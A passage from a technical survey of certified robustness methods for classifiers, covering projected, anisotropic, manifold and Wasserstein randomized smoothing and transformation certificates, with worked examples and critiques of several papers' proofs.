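With no projection, Π is the identity and its norm is √n, so the barrier remains. A projection of rank r, which keeps r dimensions, has a norm between √r and √n, so low rank alone does not guarantee a small norm. For example, with four coefficients, a projection might keep only one direction. If that direction is (1, 0, 0, 0), an l_∞ change of size 1 moves the projected part by at most 1. If it is (½, ½, ½, ½), the change (1, 1, 1, 1) moves the projected part by 2, which is √4, the same as with no projection. For the norm to be small, the subspace must have few dimensions and its directions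 must be concentrated on few coefficients.

The DCT concentrates most of a photograph's energy in a few low-frequency coefficients, so a subspace can satisfy both conditions and still retain most of the image. Awasthi and colleagues look for such a subspace by combining ordinary principal component analysis with a variant that favours directions with few nonzero entries. They keep 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel, with a relative reconstruction error of at most 0.0345.

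#### Bounding the norm

The certificate divides by ‖Π‖_{∞→2}, the maximum of ‖Πz‖₂ over all z with entries between −1 and 1, so it requires an upper bound on this norm. Computing the norm exactly is NP-hard, and searching for a z that maximizes ‖Πz‖₂ can underestimate it, just as sampling can underestimate the constants in the previous section. For a projection, ‖Πz‖₂² = zᵀΠz, so it is enough to bound zᵀΠz from above over the same set of z.

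Suppose we can find nonnegative numbers y₁, …, yₙ such that the matrix diag(y) − Π has no negative eigenvalues. Then

zᵀΠz ≤ y₁z₁² + … + yₙzₙ² ≤ y₁ + … + yₙ,

and the square root of the sum is a valid bound. Finding the smallest such sum is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation problem. Its optimum is at most π/2 times the true value of ‖Π‖²_{∞→2}, so the bound on the norm itself is at most about 25% too high.

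General-purpose solvers are slow on matrices of this size, so the paper presents a faster algorithm. It starts by weighting all coefficients equally, which gives the trivial bound √n. It then repeatedly raises the weight of the coefficients that the current solution violates most. Each round requires one eigenvector computation and produces a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop after any round and still give a valid bound.

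On CIFAR-10, the bounds for the three channels are 17.45, 17.51 and 17.39. Together they give a bound of √(17.45² + 17.51² + 17.39²) = 30.22, compared with √3,072 = 55.42 without projection. A better algorithm could not improve the bound much, since a projection of rank 600 has a norm of at least √600 ≈ 24.5.

An l_2 radius of 1.16 now gives a budget of 1.16/30.22 = 0.038 for each of the 3,072 coefficients, up from 0.021. The corners of this larger box are 2.13 from the centre, well outside the ball of radius 1.16. The certificate still covers them because much of the change between the centre and a corner does not affect the classifier's output, as in the previous section's example of a map that drops a number.

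#### The effect on accuracy

The baseline was an adversarially trained smoothed classifier without projection, so its l_2 radius was divided by 55.42. Across a range of training settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the projected classifiers had significantly higher certified accuracy for l_∞ changes in the DCT basis. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no headline numbers. Part of the gain may also come from a larger l_2 radius, because projection lets the classifier tolerate somewhat stronger noise. The experiment changed the noise and the divisor together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

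The work above concerns l_∞ changes to coefficients, which are a different set from l_∞ changes to pixels. To argue that the coefficient set is worth certifying, Awasthi and colleagues added random DCT changes that altered no pixel by more than 0.09. People could plainly see a change concentrated in one coefficient as a pattern across the image, but a change spread over many coefficients was much harder to see. A limit on each coefficient excludes the visible patterns that a limit on each pixel allows.

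### An inverse transform placed before the network

Bound propagation does not require a ball, so it can work on a band directly. Hanspal and colleagues build the transform into the network:

1. A mask selects d frequencies. Each selected coefficient gets an interval for its real part and another for its imaginary part, and all other coefficients stay at zero.
2. Linear layers with fixed weights compute the inverse Fourier transform. They handle the real and imaginary parts as separate real numbers, since most verifiers do not support complex ones.
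3. The next layer adds the resulting pattern to the image x, and two further steps clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
4. The original classifier labels the result.

An existing verifier can treat the whole chain as one network whose inputs are the coefficients. The backward pass of bound propagation is exact through linear layers, so clipping is the only step before the classifier that introduces approximation. With 49 frequencies, the network's input consists of 98 intervals. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, also add a linear layer to handle camera shake.

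#### Converting the budgets

Two theorems link a coefficient budget to a pixel budget, using the convention that the inverse transform is a plain sum. If each of d coefficients has modulus at most ε̂, no pixel changes by more than d·ε̂, and a pixel can change by exactly that much if all the waves peak there. A pixel budget of 8/255 spread over 49 frequencies therefore allows 0.00064 for each coefficient, or 0.0205 in orthonormal units on a 32 × 32 channel. For l_2, the pixel radius is √D times the coefficient radius, where D is the number of pixels. This is the factor of 32 in the table above.

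Two details need care when using these results.

The masked coefficient ball maps onto the whole pixel ball only if the mask keeps every frequency, a condition the l_2 theorem omits. If the mask keeps only the 49 lowest frequencies of a 1,024-pixel channel, the possible changes fill a 49-dimensional slice of the ball. A change to a single pixel contains all frequencies in equal strength, so it lies in the ball but not in the slice. A certificate for the pixel ball therefore covers the masked set, but the converse does not hold.

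The l_∞ theorem limits the modulus of each complex coefficient, but the verifier takes intervals. If the real and imaginary parts can each range from −ε̂ to ε̂, they form a square, and the modulus can reach √2·ε̂ at its corners. This larger modulus can also increase the change to a pixel, since the coefficient ε̂(1 − i) contributes √2·ε̂ wherever its wave has turned by 45 degrees. A certificate computed on the square is still sound, because the square contains the disc of radius ε̂. However, to be sure of covering the square, a pixel certificate has to hold up to √2 × 8/255, or about 11.3/255, rather than the 8/255 that the theorem suggests.

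The DCT has real coefficients and avoids this second problem. Its conversion factor is the largest sum of the permitted waves' absolute weights at any one pixel. For the 49 lowest coefficients of a 32 × 32 channel, the factor is about 2.72, so a pixel budget of 8/255 allows each coefficient to change by up to 0.0115. The smoothing certificate of radius 1.16 allows changes of up to 0.166 in each of the same coefficients, about 14 times as much, but it applies to a different classifier and holds only with high confidence.

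#### Experiments and certified training

The experiments use CNN7, a network with five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 62,000 nonlinear units. Hanspal and colleagues set the coefficient budgets to match pixel budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, and varied the mask from a single frequency to the 49 around the lowest. In a run with the DCT, they compared a normally trained network with one trained on pixel attacks and one trained for pixel certificates. All three had non-trivial verified accuracy only with masks limited to low frequencies. Attacks found no errors that the verifier had ruled out, as soundness requires.

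Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss over the whole perturbation set. On frequency sets, it improved verified robustness by up to 50%. Training for one band should reduce ordinary accuracy less than training for a full pixel ball, because the network can still use fine detail outside the band.

A second kind of set has only one parameter, which moves the strength of each frequency in a daytime photograph towards that of a night-time photograph. The positions of the waves, which carry most of the shapes, stay the same. The parameter runs from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which gives it the full night-time strengths. The verifier could certify only small values of the parameter, even for a network trained on images mixed in the same way. Certified training might help, but the added layers depend on the pair of photographs, and rebuilding them for every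 batch was too slow.

### A graph Fourier transform that depends on the input

A point cloud has no pixel grid, so the sinusoidal bases used for images do not apply directly. The graph Fourier transform instead builds a basis from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, with higher weights for closer pairs. The graph Laplacian is a matrix with each point's total link weight on the diagonal and the negative weight of each link elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are patterns over the points, ordered from smooth to rapidly varying. They form the columns of an orthogonal matrix U, and the coefficients of a cloud X are UᵀX.

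*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) bases a certificate called FreqCert on this transform. FreqCert keeps the 128 lowest frequencies, following *Improving Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition from a Fourier Perspective* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which used the transform to study corrupted point clouds. It assigns each point a dominant frequency, the one whose pattern is strongest at that point. It divides the spectrum into 32 bands and samples 128 points for each band, favouring those whose dominant frequency is close to the band's centre. A network classifies each of the 32 partial clouds, and FreqCert takes the majority vote as its prediction.

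The certificate relies on the idea that a small movement of the points changes few dominant frequencies, and therefore few of the partial clouds. If at most 15 of the 32 votes change, the majority vote stays the same. On ModelNet40, a dataset of 40 kinds of computer-designed objects, Zhou and colleagues report certified accuracy above zero up to an l_2 radius of 0.12. Their smoothing baseline certified nothing beyond 0.02.

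#### Which basis the proof uses

FreqCert computes a graph and its eigenvectors from the point cloud it receives, so when an attacker moves the points, it builds a new graph and gets new eigenvectors. However, the proof uses the same eigenvectors to compare each point's frequencies before and after the attack. It therefore assumes that the system still has the original cloud's eigenvectors, but a deployed system receives only the altered cloud.

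Parseval's identity does not repair the proof, because the transform preserves distances for a fixed U, and here the two clouds have different matrices. Links appear and disappear abruptly when a point's nearest neighbours change, and two eigenvectors with almost equal eigenvalues can mix after a tiny change to the graph. A repaired proof would have to bound the change in the Laplacian and use the gaps between all 128 eigenvalues. The published formula uses only the gap after the 128th, which limits how far the 128 eigenvectors can drift as a group but not how much they mix with one another.

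#### Points that move inside a partial cloud

Fixing the basis would still leave a larger problem. It does not follow that every vote stays the same if every partial cloud keeps the same points, as the proof concludes, because those points have moved and the network takes their coordinates as input.

A network that outputs "chair" when it receives exactly the original coordinates and "table" otherwise is a counterexample to FreqCert's certificate. Shifting the whole cloud sideways by a millionth of a unit preserves all distances between points, so the graph, the eigenvectors and the dominant frequencies stay the same. With the same random draws, each partial cloud contains the same points, but their coordinates have shifted, so all 32 votes switch to "table". Voting defences against added or deleted points do not have this weakness, because a partial cloud that contains no altered point is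 identical to the original. An l_2 attack, however, can alter every partial cloud by moving all the points at once. A valid certificate would need a guarantee for the network on each partial cloud, which FreqCert does not provide.

The formula for the radius also contains an algebraic error. The proof derives a threshold for each point proportional to 1/(4√K), where K = 128 is the number of frequencies, but the factor becomes √K/4 when the proof sums the thresholds. This makes the final radius K/2 = 64 times what the thresholds support. If the experiments used the printed formula, the reported 0.12 corresponds to about 0.0019, even before accounting for the other two problems.

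The attack experiments do not depend on the proof. FreqCert kept more than 70% accuracy against a standard gradient attack of l_2 size 1.0, which is evidence that it resists this attack. The certified radii should not be used as guarantees.

#### The smoothing baseline

Zhou and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuited to point clouds because small movements disrupt the links between neighbours. But the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier that takes a fixed number of coordinates, including theirs.

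The baseline is weak because it uses too much noise. Their proof assumes that every point lies within a distance of 1 from the origin, and the baseline adds noise with σ = 0.5 to each coordinate, enough to blur most objects beyond recognition. At that noise level, a radius of 0.02 means that p_A was only about 0.516, so the network predicted the top class for barely more than half of the noisy inputs. The comparison includes no smaller σ. Smoothing does much better on point clouds when the noise is designed for particular deformations. *TPC* (2022) raised certified accuracy from 20.3% to 83.8% for twists of up to 20 degrees in either direction around the vertical axis.

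## Linear maps that stretch or discard directions

An orthogonal transform turns a certified ball into another ball of the same radius. If a linear map stretches some directions more than others, the certified set becomes an ellipsoid, and if it discards directions, the set becomes a cylinder that extends without limit along them. In some directions, either shape can contain perturbations many times longer than 1.16, the smoothing radius in the running example.

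### From balls to ellipsoids

Standard smoothing adds equally strong noise in every direction. Suppose instead that the noise η is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the noise on each input value, and the other entries describe how the noise on different values varies together. Assume for now that there is some noise in every direction, so that Σ has an inverse.

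The certificate follows from a change of coordinates known as whitening. Let W = Σ^{−1/2}, write u = Wx, and define f̃(u) = f(W⁻¹u), which is the original classifier in the new coordinates. The noise there is Wη, and its covariance is

WΣWᵀ = Σ^{−1/2} Σ Σ^{−1/2} = I.

This is ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to f̃ with σ = 1. The label stays constant while ‖Wδ‖₂ is below Φ⁻¹(p_A). Squaring both sides gives the certified set in the original coordinates:

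δᵀΣ⁻¹δ < Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

The axes of this ellipsoid point along the eigenvectors of Σ. Each half-axis is Φ⁻¹(p_A) times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction.

For example, take two input values and Σ = diag(1, 0.01), so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the first value and 0.1 on the second. With p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A)² is about 5.41 and the certified set is

δ₁² + 100·δ₂² < 5.41.

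This ellipse extends 2.33 along the first axis and 0.233 along the second. The change (2, 0) gives 4, so it lies inside. The change (0, 0.3) gives 9, so it lies outside, even though it is less than a sixth as long.

Here W = diag(1, 10), which stretches distances by up to L = 10. The conversion rule r/L from the second section would certify only a disc of radius 0.233, the largest that fits inside the ellipse. Certifying the whole ellipse avoids that loss. No larger set can be certified without more information about f, because whitening is invertible and the worst-case linear classifier carries over to the new coordinates. To certify the longer axis, f must still return the winning label 99% of the time under the stronger noise.

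Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, reach the same ellipsoid by generalising the 1/σ Lipschitz bound from the first section. Their argument also works for other noise. If the noise on value i is uniform between −λᵢ and λᵢ, the certified set is a stretched diamond,

|δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δₙ|/λₙ ≤ p_A − p_B,

where p_B is the probability of the runner-up label.

### Comparing ellipsoids by volume

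One certificate is clearly better than another if its set contains the other's. An ellipsoid contains a ball of radius R around the same centre exactly when its shortest half-axis is at least R. The ellipse above therefore contains no disc of radius greater than 0.233, and a disc of radius 0.5 neither contains the ellipse nor lies inside it.

To rank such pairs, Eiras and colleagues compare volumes. An ellipsoid with half-axes a₁, …, aₙ has the same volume as a ball of radius

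(a₁ × … × aₙ)^{1/n},

which they call the proxy radius. For the ellipse it is √(2.33 × 0.233) ≈ 0.74.

The proxy radius is much easier to interpret than the volume, because lengthening every half-axis by 1% in 3,072 dimensions multiplies the volume by about 19 trillion. Neither measure depends on which directions are long. If an ellipsoid becomes twice as long in a direction no attacker would use and half as long in one that matters, both measures stay the same.

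ANCER searches for a separate diagonal Σ for each test image, maximising the proxy radius while trying to keep the best certified ball for that image inside the ellipsoid. The search takes 100 gradient steps with 100 noise samples each. The usual certification procedure then runs with the chosen Σ. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained by Cohen and colleagues' method, certified accuracy at an l_2 radius of 0.5 was 51% with a fixed σ, 62% with the best σ for each image and 77% with ANCER. On ImageNet at radius 1.0, the figures were 41%, 46% and 62%. The average proxy radius on CIFAR-10, counting misclassified images as zero, rose from 0.72 with a fixed σ to 1.77 with ANCER.

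The brightening by 0.05 from the first section has length 2.77, and even an ellipsoid with that proxy radius would not cover it. A diagonal Σ can favour individual pixels but not patterns across them. In the direction of uniform brightening, the ellipsoid reaches r divided by the root mean square of 1/σᵢ, where r = Φ⁻¹(p_A) and σᵢ is the noise level on value i. This distance is never more than the proxy radius. Favouring brightness requires a Σ with off-diagonal entries, or equivalently one that is diagonal in the frequency domain.

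### Why the covariance cannot follow the input freely

ANCER chooses a new Σ for each image, but the theorem compares the votes at x and at a nearby input z under the same noise. A system that receives z chooses Σ from z, and if this differs from the Σ chosen at x, the certificate computed at x does not cover the system's prediction at z.

In high dimensions, even a small difference in σ can break the guarantee. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on 3,072 values has a typical length of about 27.7, with a standard deviation of only about 0.35. If f returns "cat" for every image within 28.4 of x and "dog" for all others, it classifies about 97% of the noisy copies of x as "cat", which gives a certified radius of about 0.97. At an image z at distance 0.5 from x, the system uses σ = 0.525. The noise then has a typical length of 29.1, so f classifies about 97% of the noisy copies of z as "dog". The 5%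 increase in σ has changed the majority class well within the supposedly certified radius.

The relative spread of the noise length is about 1/√(2n), or 1.3% for n = 3,072, so the tolerable variation in σ shrinks as images grow. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann showed in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2022) that a varying σ is safe only if it changes slowly with the input. According to *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023), Súkeník et al. also observed that ANCER's certificates are mathematically incorrect if the system simply optimises Σ afresh each time.

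Eiras and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a memory of the inputs already certified, so that new certificates stay consistent with old ones. Their reported results come from a classifier that uses this memory and abstains whenever two certified regions overlap. However, each prediction then requires a search through the memory, and the answer for an image can depend on which images came before it. Pfrommer and colleagues object that this makes it unclear which classifier the certificate describes, since the classifier changes after every input.

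Using one Σ for all inputs removes the difficulty. Σ can still have long and short axes, but they have to suit the whole dataset.

### Projecting before smoothing

Pfrommer and colleagues use one fixed map for all images and discard directions instead of stretching them. They compute the principal components of the training images, which are orthogonal patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them, and keep the first p. Let U be the matrix with these patterns as its columns. The system then works as follows:

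1. Reduce the image x to p numbers, Uᵀx.
2. Add Gaussian noise to those p numbers many times.
3. Multiply each noisy copy by U to turn it back into an image, and classify it.
4. Take the majority vote and compute the usual radius R.

The certificate covers every change δ with ‖Uᵀδ‖₂ < R. The classifier depends only on the input's components in the p directions the map keeps, so this set is a ball in those directions and is unbounded in the discarded ones, like the infinite strip in the second section.

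Projection also allows stronger noise. Noise with standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√n in the full n-dimensional space, but only about σ√p in a p-dimensional subspace. Awasthi and colleagues, whose low-rank projections eased the √n barrier in the DCT domain, also use this for l_2 certificates. Keeping 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel lets σ grow by a factor of up to √(1,024/200) ≈ 2.3 for the same total noise. They also prove that adding noise before the projection gives the same votes as adding it afterwards, so the method only requires inserting one linear layer into an ordinary smoothed classifier. On CIFAR-10, among classifiers with at least 35% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, theirs reached about 65% ordinary accuracy, compared with about 50% for the earlier method.

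#### The volume of a cylinder

An infinite cylinder has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part containing valid images. They shift pixel values to run from −½ to ½, which makes the valid images a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions. Their lower bound on the certified volume is

v_p·R^p × (1 − 2R − 2t)^{d−p},

where v_p is the volume of a p-dimensional ball of radius 1. The first part is the volume of the ball in the retained directions. The second bounds how much room the cube leaves in the discarded ones, using a theorem that any slice through the centre of such a cube has a volume of at least 1. Here t measures how far the slice through x misses the centre: it is the smallest value that the largest absolute pixel value can take among all points with the same projection as x.

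A larger R increases the first part but reduces the second, so the radius that gives the best bound may be smaller than the certified one. For p = 450 and d = 3,072, this radius is never more than 450/6,144 ≈ 0.073. The true volume can therefore be far greater than the bound.

The published comparison gives median volumes as powers of ten. Converting them to the radius of a ball of equal volume makes the differences easier to judge:

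| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: log₁₀ volume | CIFAR-10: equivalent radius | SVHN: accuracy | SVHN: log₁₀ volume | SVHN: equivalent radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 87.8% | −4,377 | 0.50 | 92.6% | −4,280 | 0.54 |
| ANCER without memory | 87.4% | −3,881 | 0.73 | 91.2% | −4,031 | 0.65 |
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | −3,175 | 1.24 | 91.4% | −1,578 | 4.11 |

SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, for which 150 components are enough. The table's ANCER row favors ANCER, since its volumes come from certificates that are invalid without the memory. On CIFAR-10, projected smoothing certifies a volume 706 orders of magnitude larger than ANCER's, which corresponds to a radius 1.7 times as large.

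#### What the discarded directions contribute

Volume in the discarded directions would be of little use if no attack worked there, so Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprojected network, trained with Gaussian noise, using only the low-variance components. This attack succeeded about as often as an ordinary one when given roughly four times the l_∞ budget. People could still recognise the altered images easily, and random noise of the same size did much less damage. The unprojected network therefore responds to unnecessary patterns, and projection provably removes that weakness.

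Projection improves certified robustness little in the retained directions, where the certified radii were similar to those of standard smoothing in pixel space. Uniform brightening is a change in these directions, because photographs vary greatly in overall brightness and principal component analysis keeps that variation. The cylinder can include very large changes in fine texture and still exclude a brightness shift of 0.05.

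The cylinder also covers discarded detail that should affect the label. If two classes differ only in fine texture, the projection makes them indistinguishable, and the certificate confirms that the classifier treats them alike.

### Noise only where an attacker can act

In some applications the important directions are known in advance. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) studies language models that read a description of a network connection and decide whether it is an attack. For instance, an attacker can choose the size of outgoing packets but not how many bytes the other machine sends back. Li adds Gaussian noise only to the features the attacker directly controls, 14 of 25 in one dataset, and certifies an l_2 ball in those features.

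Leaving a feature free of noise has the opposite effect to discarding it. With Σ = diag(1, 0), the classifier still receives the exact second value, so the certificate covers only a line segment along which that value is fixed. If a projection drops the second value instead, the certificate covers any change in it. Li's guarantee therefore depends on correctly identifying the features that an attacker cannot alter.

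The advantage of adding noise only to the controllable features depends on the baseline. On the dataset with 14 controllable features, one model had a certified accuracy of 76% at radius 0.05 with this noise, against 4% when Li added noise to every feature. But Li had trained that model with noise on the controllable features alone. A model trained with noise on all features reached 57%, which is a fairer baseline and cuts the advantage from 72 points to 19. Against the same kind of baseline, the advantage for a second model was 4 points, and on another dataset the baseline did better, with 99% against 82%.

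Li also took the models trained with noise on all features and certified them on random feature sets of the same size as the controllable set. Average certified accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for the controllable features. Choosing the controllable features does not reliably raise accuracy, but it makes the certificate cover the changes an attacker can make.

Some controllable features are flags set to 0 or 1, and flipping one is a change of length 1. With σ = 0.25 and 200 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed about 0.46, so no certificate at that noise level covers a flipped flag. Li describes the guarantee as conservative for flags because a small change cannot flip one, but an attacker who controls a flag is not limited to small changes.

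### Noise shaped by neighbouring images

A list of controllable features is not available for faces or street scenes. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, estimate the relevant directions from data instead. They assume that real images lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension than pixel space, called the data manifold, and that differences between similar images show which way the surface runs. For each input x, their method works as follows:

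1. Find the 500 images in a reference dataset that are closest to x in l_2 distance.
2. Compute their covariance matrix, and from it the principal directions and the variance λⱼ along each.
3. Draw Gaussian noise in those directions only, with standard deviation σ√λⱼ in direction j, and add it to x.
4. Run the usual smoothing procedure, with 30 noisy copies to select a label and 100 to bound p_A.
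5. Unless the procedure abstains, return the label and an ellipsoid with half-axes σΦ⁻¹(p_A)√λⱼ.

At moderate noise levels, the noisy faces still look like faces. The mouth may open or close, and the hair or skin tone may change, whereas ordinary noise produces grain.

The main test is to classify whether people in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, are smiling. At σ = 1.0, certified accuracy on 100 test images was 86% with manifold smoothing and 45% with ordinary smoothing. These figures count every correct prediction with a positive certified radius, however small. The 45% also overstates how well ordinary smoothing works, because at high noise its classifier predicts "not smiling" for almost any picture. On a segmentation task at σ = 0.5, where the network labels each pixel of a face, manifold smoothing certified 84% of pixels correctly and ordinary smoothing certified 27%.

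#### The guarantee holds one covariance fixed

Niazi and colleagues compute the covariance at x and keep it fixed when comparing x with another image z. Their theorem is correct for a classifier with that fixed covariance, but a deployed system receives only z and estimates a new covariance from z's neighbours. ANCER needed a memory to solve this problem, and manifold smoothing has none. FreqCert's proof in the previous section has a similar gap.

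A two-dimensional example shows how the guarantee can fail. Let the reference points lie on a horizontal line and on a vertical line that crosses it to the right of x. Let f return A within 0.01 of the horizontal line and B elsewhere. If x and all its neighbours lie on the horizontal line, the noise at x is almost entirely horizontal, and f returns A for nearly all noisy copies of x. The certified set extends along the line towards the crossing. At a point z inside that set but closer to the crossing, some neighbours lie on the vertical line. The noise at z therefore has a vertical part, which moves nearly all noisy copies more than 0.01 from the horizontal line, and the system returns B.

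The paper also proves that the estimated ellipsoid approaches the true local shape of the data as the number of neighbours k grows, provided that the neighbourhood stays small compared with the curvature of the manifold. This result concerns how well the set matches real variation, not whether the label survives a change of covariance. It also guarantees little at the settings used, because the error includes a term of about √(m/k), where m is the dimension of the manifold. The experiments keep all 500 directions from 500 neighbours, and if the manifold had 500 dimensions, that term would be about 1.

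#### The set is thin in most directions

The face images have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and 500 neighbours can supply at most 500 directions, so the certified ellipsoid has no thickness in the remaining 150,028 or more. A small change to one pixel of x will almost always move the image outside the ellipsoid, as will nearly all ordinary camera noise. In Li's application, an attacker could not use the excluded directions, but here an attacker can change a single pixel. The certificate therefore covers a particular kind of natural variation and does not protect against adversarial perturbations in general.

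#### Equal σ does not mean equal noise

Ordinary smoothing with σ = 1.0 adds noise with a typical length of 388 to a face image. Manifold smoothing with the same σ adds noise of length 60.5, because it acts in far fewer directions. Niazi and colleagues therefore test two fairer baselines with the same noise length as their method. One spreads the noise evenly over all pixel values, and the other over the neighbours' principal directions.

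| σ | Length of ordinary noise | Length of manifold noise | Certified accuracy, ordinary | Matched length, all directions | Matched length, neighbours' directions | Manifold smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 30.3 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 388 | 60.5 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 776 | 121 | 45% | 45% | 69% | 72% |

Matching the length closes most of the gap at σ = 0.5 but almost none of it at σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.0, most of the improvement comes from restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions, which raises the result from 47% to 82%. Scaling each direction by its variance adds another 4 points, or four images out of 100.

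The classifiers were not trained on noisy images, which puts ordinary smoothing at a further disadvantage. Cohen and colleagues train their networks with the noise they later use for certification, and Li's results show how much that can matter. Training each network on the type of noise used to certify it would give a better estimate of the benefit.

### Wasserstein smoothing

Ellipsoids and cylinders measure change by how much each value or pattern increases or decreases, whereas Wasserstein distance measures how far brightness has to move. For one colour channel, with brightness scaled to total 1, the distance between two images is the smallest total movement that turns one into the other, where moving an amount *a* by one pixel horizontally or vertically adds *a* to the total. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, derived a certificate for this distance by adding noise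 to the movements.

A long move is a chain of moves between neighbouring pixels, so one signed number for each neighbouring pair is enough to describe any rearrangement. A 32 × 32 channel has 1,984 such pairs. Call the list of numbers a flow, φ. A linear map D turns a flow into a change in the image by subtracting each amount from one pixel and adding it to its neighbour. The cost of the flow is ‖φ‖₁, the sum of its absolute values, and the distance is

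W(x, x′) = the smallest ‖φ‖₁ for which x + Dφ = x′.

Many flows produce the same image. Sending the same amount around a square of four pixels, for example, costs something but changes nothing, so D shrinks some nonzero flows to zero and its lower distortion constant is m = 0. The certificate is valid all the same. To see why, let the smoothed classifier take a majority vote over f(x + Dη), where η contains independent noise on every pair of neighbours. If x′ = x + Dφ, then

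x′ + Dη = x + D(φ + η).

Moving the image from x to x′ therefore has the same effect on the votes as moving the noise by φ. This holds for every flow that leads to x′, including the minimum-cost flow. A certificate for all flows with cost below r covers every image those flows can reach, and these are exactly the images with W(x, x′) < r. Higher-cost flows to the same image don't affect the guarantee, because the distance is defined by the minimum cost and f depends only on the resulting image.

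What remains is a certificate for the l_1 norm of the flow. Laplace noise, whose density is proportional to e^{−|η|/b} for each number, provides one. Moving the noise by φ multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^{‖φ‖₁/b}. All labels other than the winner start with a combined probability of at most 1 − p_A, so they stay below one half as long as

‖φ‖₁ < b·ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

With p_A = 0.99, the certified Wasserstein radius is about 3.9b.

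Levine and Feizi presented this as the first certified defence against Wasserstein attacks. On the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST and on CIFAR-10, their smoothed classifiers were significantly more accurate under such attacks than unprotected networks.

The certified radius is small compared with everyday movements. In a 32 × 32 channel with a total brightness of 1, the average pixel holds about 0.001. Each interior pixel belongs to four neighbouring pairs, so noise with b = 0.00035 changes it by about the same amount. At that noise level and with p_A = 0.99, the certificate allows about 0.14% of the brightness to move by one pixel. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel gives a distance of 1 if nothing leaves the frame, more than 700 times the certified radius. The distance is this large because it adds up the movement of every bit of brightness, although a single number describes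 the shift.

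## Rotation, blur, colour and other transformations with a few parameters

A rotation, a blur or a change of contrast has a single parameter, as a sideways shift does, and a certificate can bound that parameter directly.

Let φ(x, α) denote the image that a transformation with parameter α makes from x. Smoothing over the parameter means drawing many random values β, classifying each φ(x, β) and taking the majority vote. For brightness, for example, the vote is taken over lighter and darker copies of the image, with no pixel noise added.

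### When two transformations equal one

Suppose an attacker turns x into φ(x, α). The smoothed classifier then votes on the images φ(φ(x, α), β), where β is random noise. If applying α and then β always gives the same image as applying α + β once, these images equal φ(x, α + β). The attack then only shifts the noise by α, so the smoothing theorem applies to the parameter as it does to pixels. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A), measured in the parameter's unit. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) proves this for any number of parameters.

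Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, use a broader condition. They call a transformation resolvable if

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ_α(β))

for a known function γ_α that is smooth, has an invertible derivative and never sends two values of β to the same value. The additive case is γ_α(β) = α + β.

The argument requires the transformation to preserve composition. It doesn't need the distortion constants m and L because it doesn't use pixel distances. Changing brightness by adding b to every pixel value meets this requirement, since adding b and then b′ is the same as adding b + b′. With σ = 0.4 and p_A = 0.99, the certified brightness radius is 0.93. On a 32 × 32 colour image, a shift of that size has a pixel length of about 52, compared with 1.16 for the pixel certificate in the running example.

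Li and colleagues certify 70.0% of ImageNet test images for all brightness shifts up to 0.4. Random shifts of that size cut an undefended network's accuracy from 74.4% to about 20%.

Clipping breaks the composition rule. Brightening a pixel value of 0.8 by 0.5 gives 1 after clipping, and darkening the result by 0.5 gives 0.5 instead of 0.8. The certificate therefore requires the shifted image to reach the classifier unclipped.

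### Gamma correction and contrast

Gamma correction raises every pixel value to a power g. Values of g below 1 lighten the picture and values above 1 darken it. Applying two corrections in a row multiplies their exponents, because (x^g)^h = x^(gh). Using the logarithm of the exponent as the parameter turns this multiplication into addition, so the combined correction has parameter ln g + ln h.

With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 on k and p_A = 0.99, the certificate covers |k| < 0.70, which corresponds to every g = e^k from about 0.50 to 2.01. Contrast changes can be certified in the same way if the contrast factor is written as e^k.

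Gamma correction keeps values between 0 and 1, so it needs no clipping, but storing the result in 8 bits still loses information. With g = 2, the grey levels 0 to 11 out of 255 all round to 0, and no later correction can separate them.

A combined change of brightness and contrast, e^k(x + b), is resolvable but not additive. Applying (k, b) and then (k′, b′) gives

e^(k+k′)·(x + b + e^(−k)b′).

The attacker's contrast change therefore rescales the brightness noise b′ as well as shifting it. Li and colleagues handle this in two steps. They first compute how far the winning probability can fall when the brightness noise changes from standard deviation τ to e^(−k)τ. They then apply the ellipsoid certificate from the previous section with the new noise, using the reduced probability p̃_A:

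√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃_A).

For example, let σ = τ = 0.3 and p_A = 0.99. Increasing the contrast by 22% (k = 0.2) lowers the guaranteed probability to 0.988. The certificate then covers brightness shifts up to 0.53, compared with 0.70 when the contrast is unchanged.

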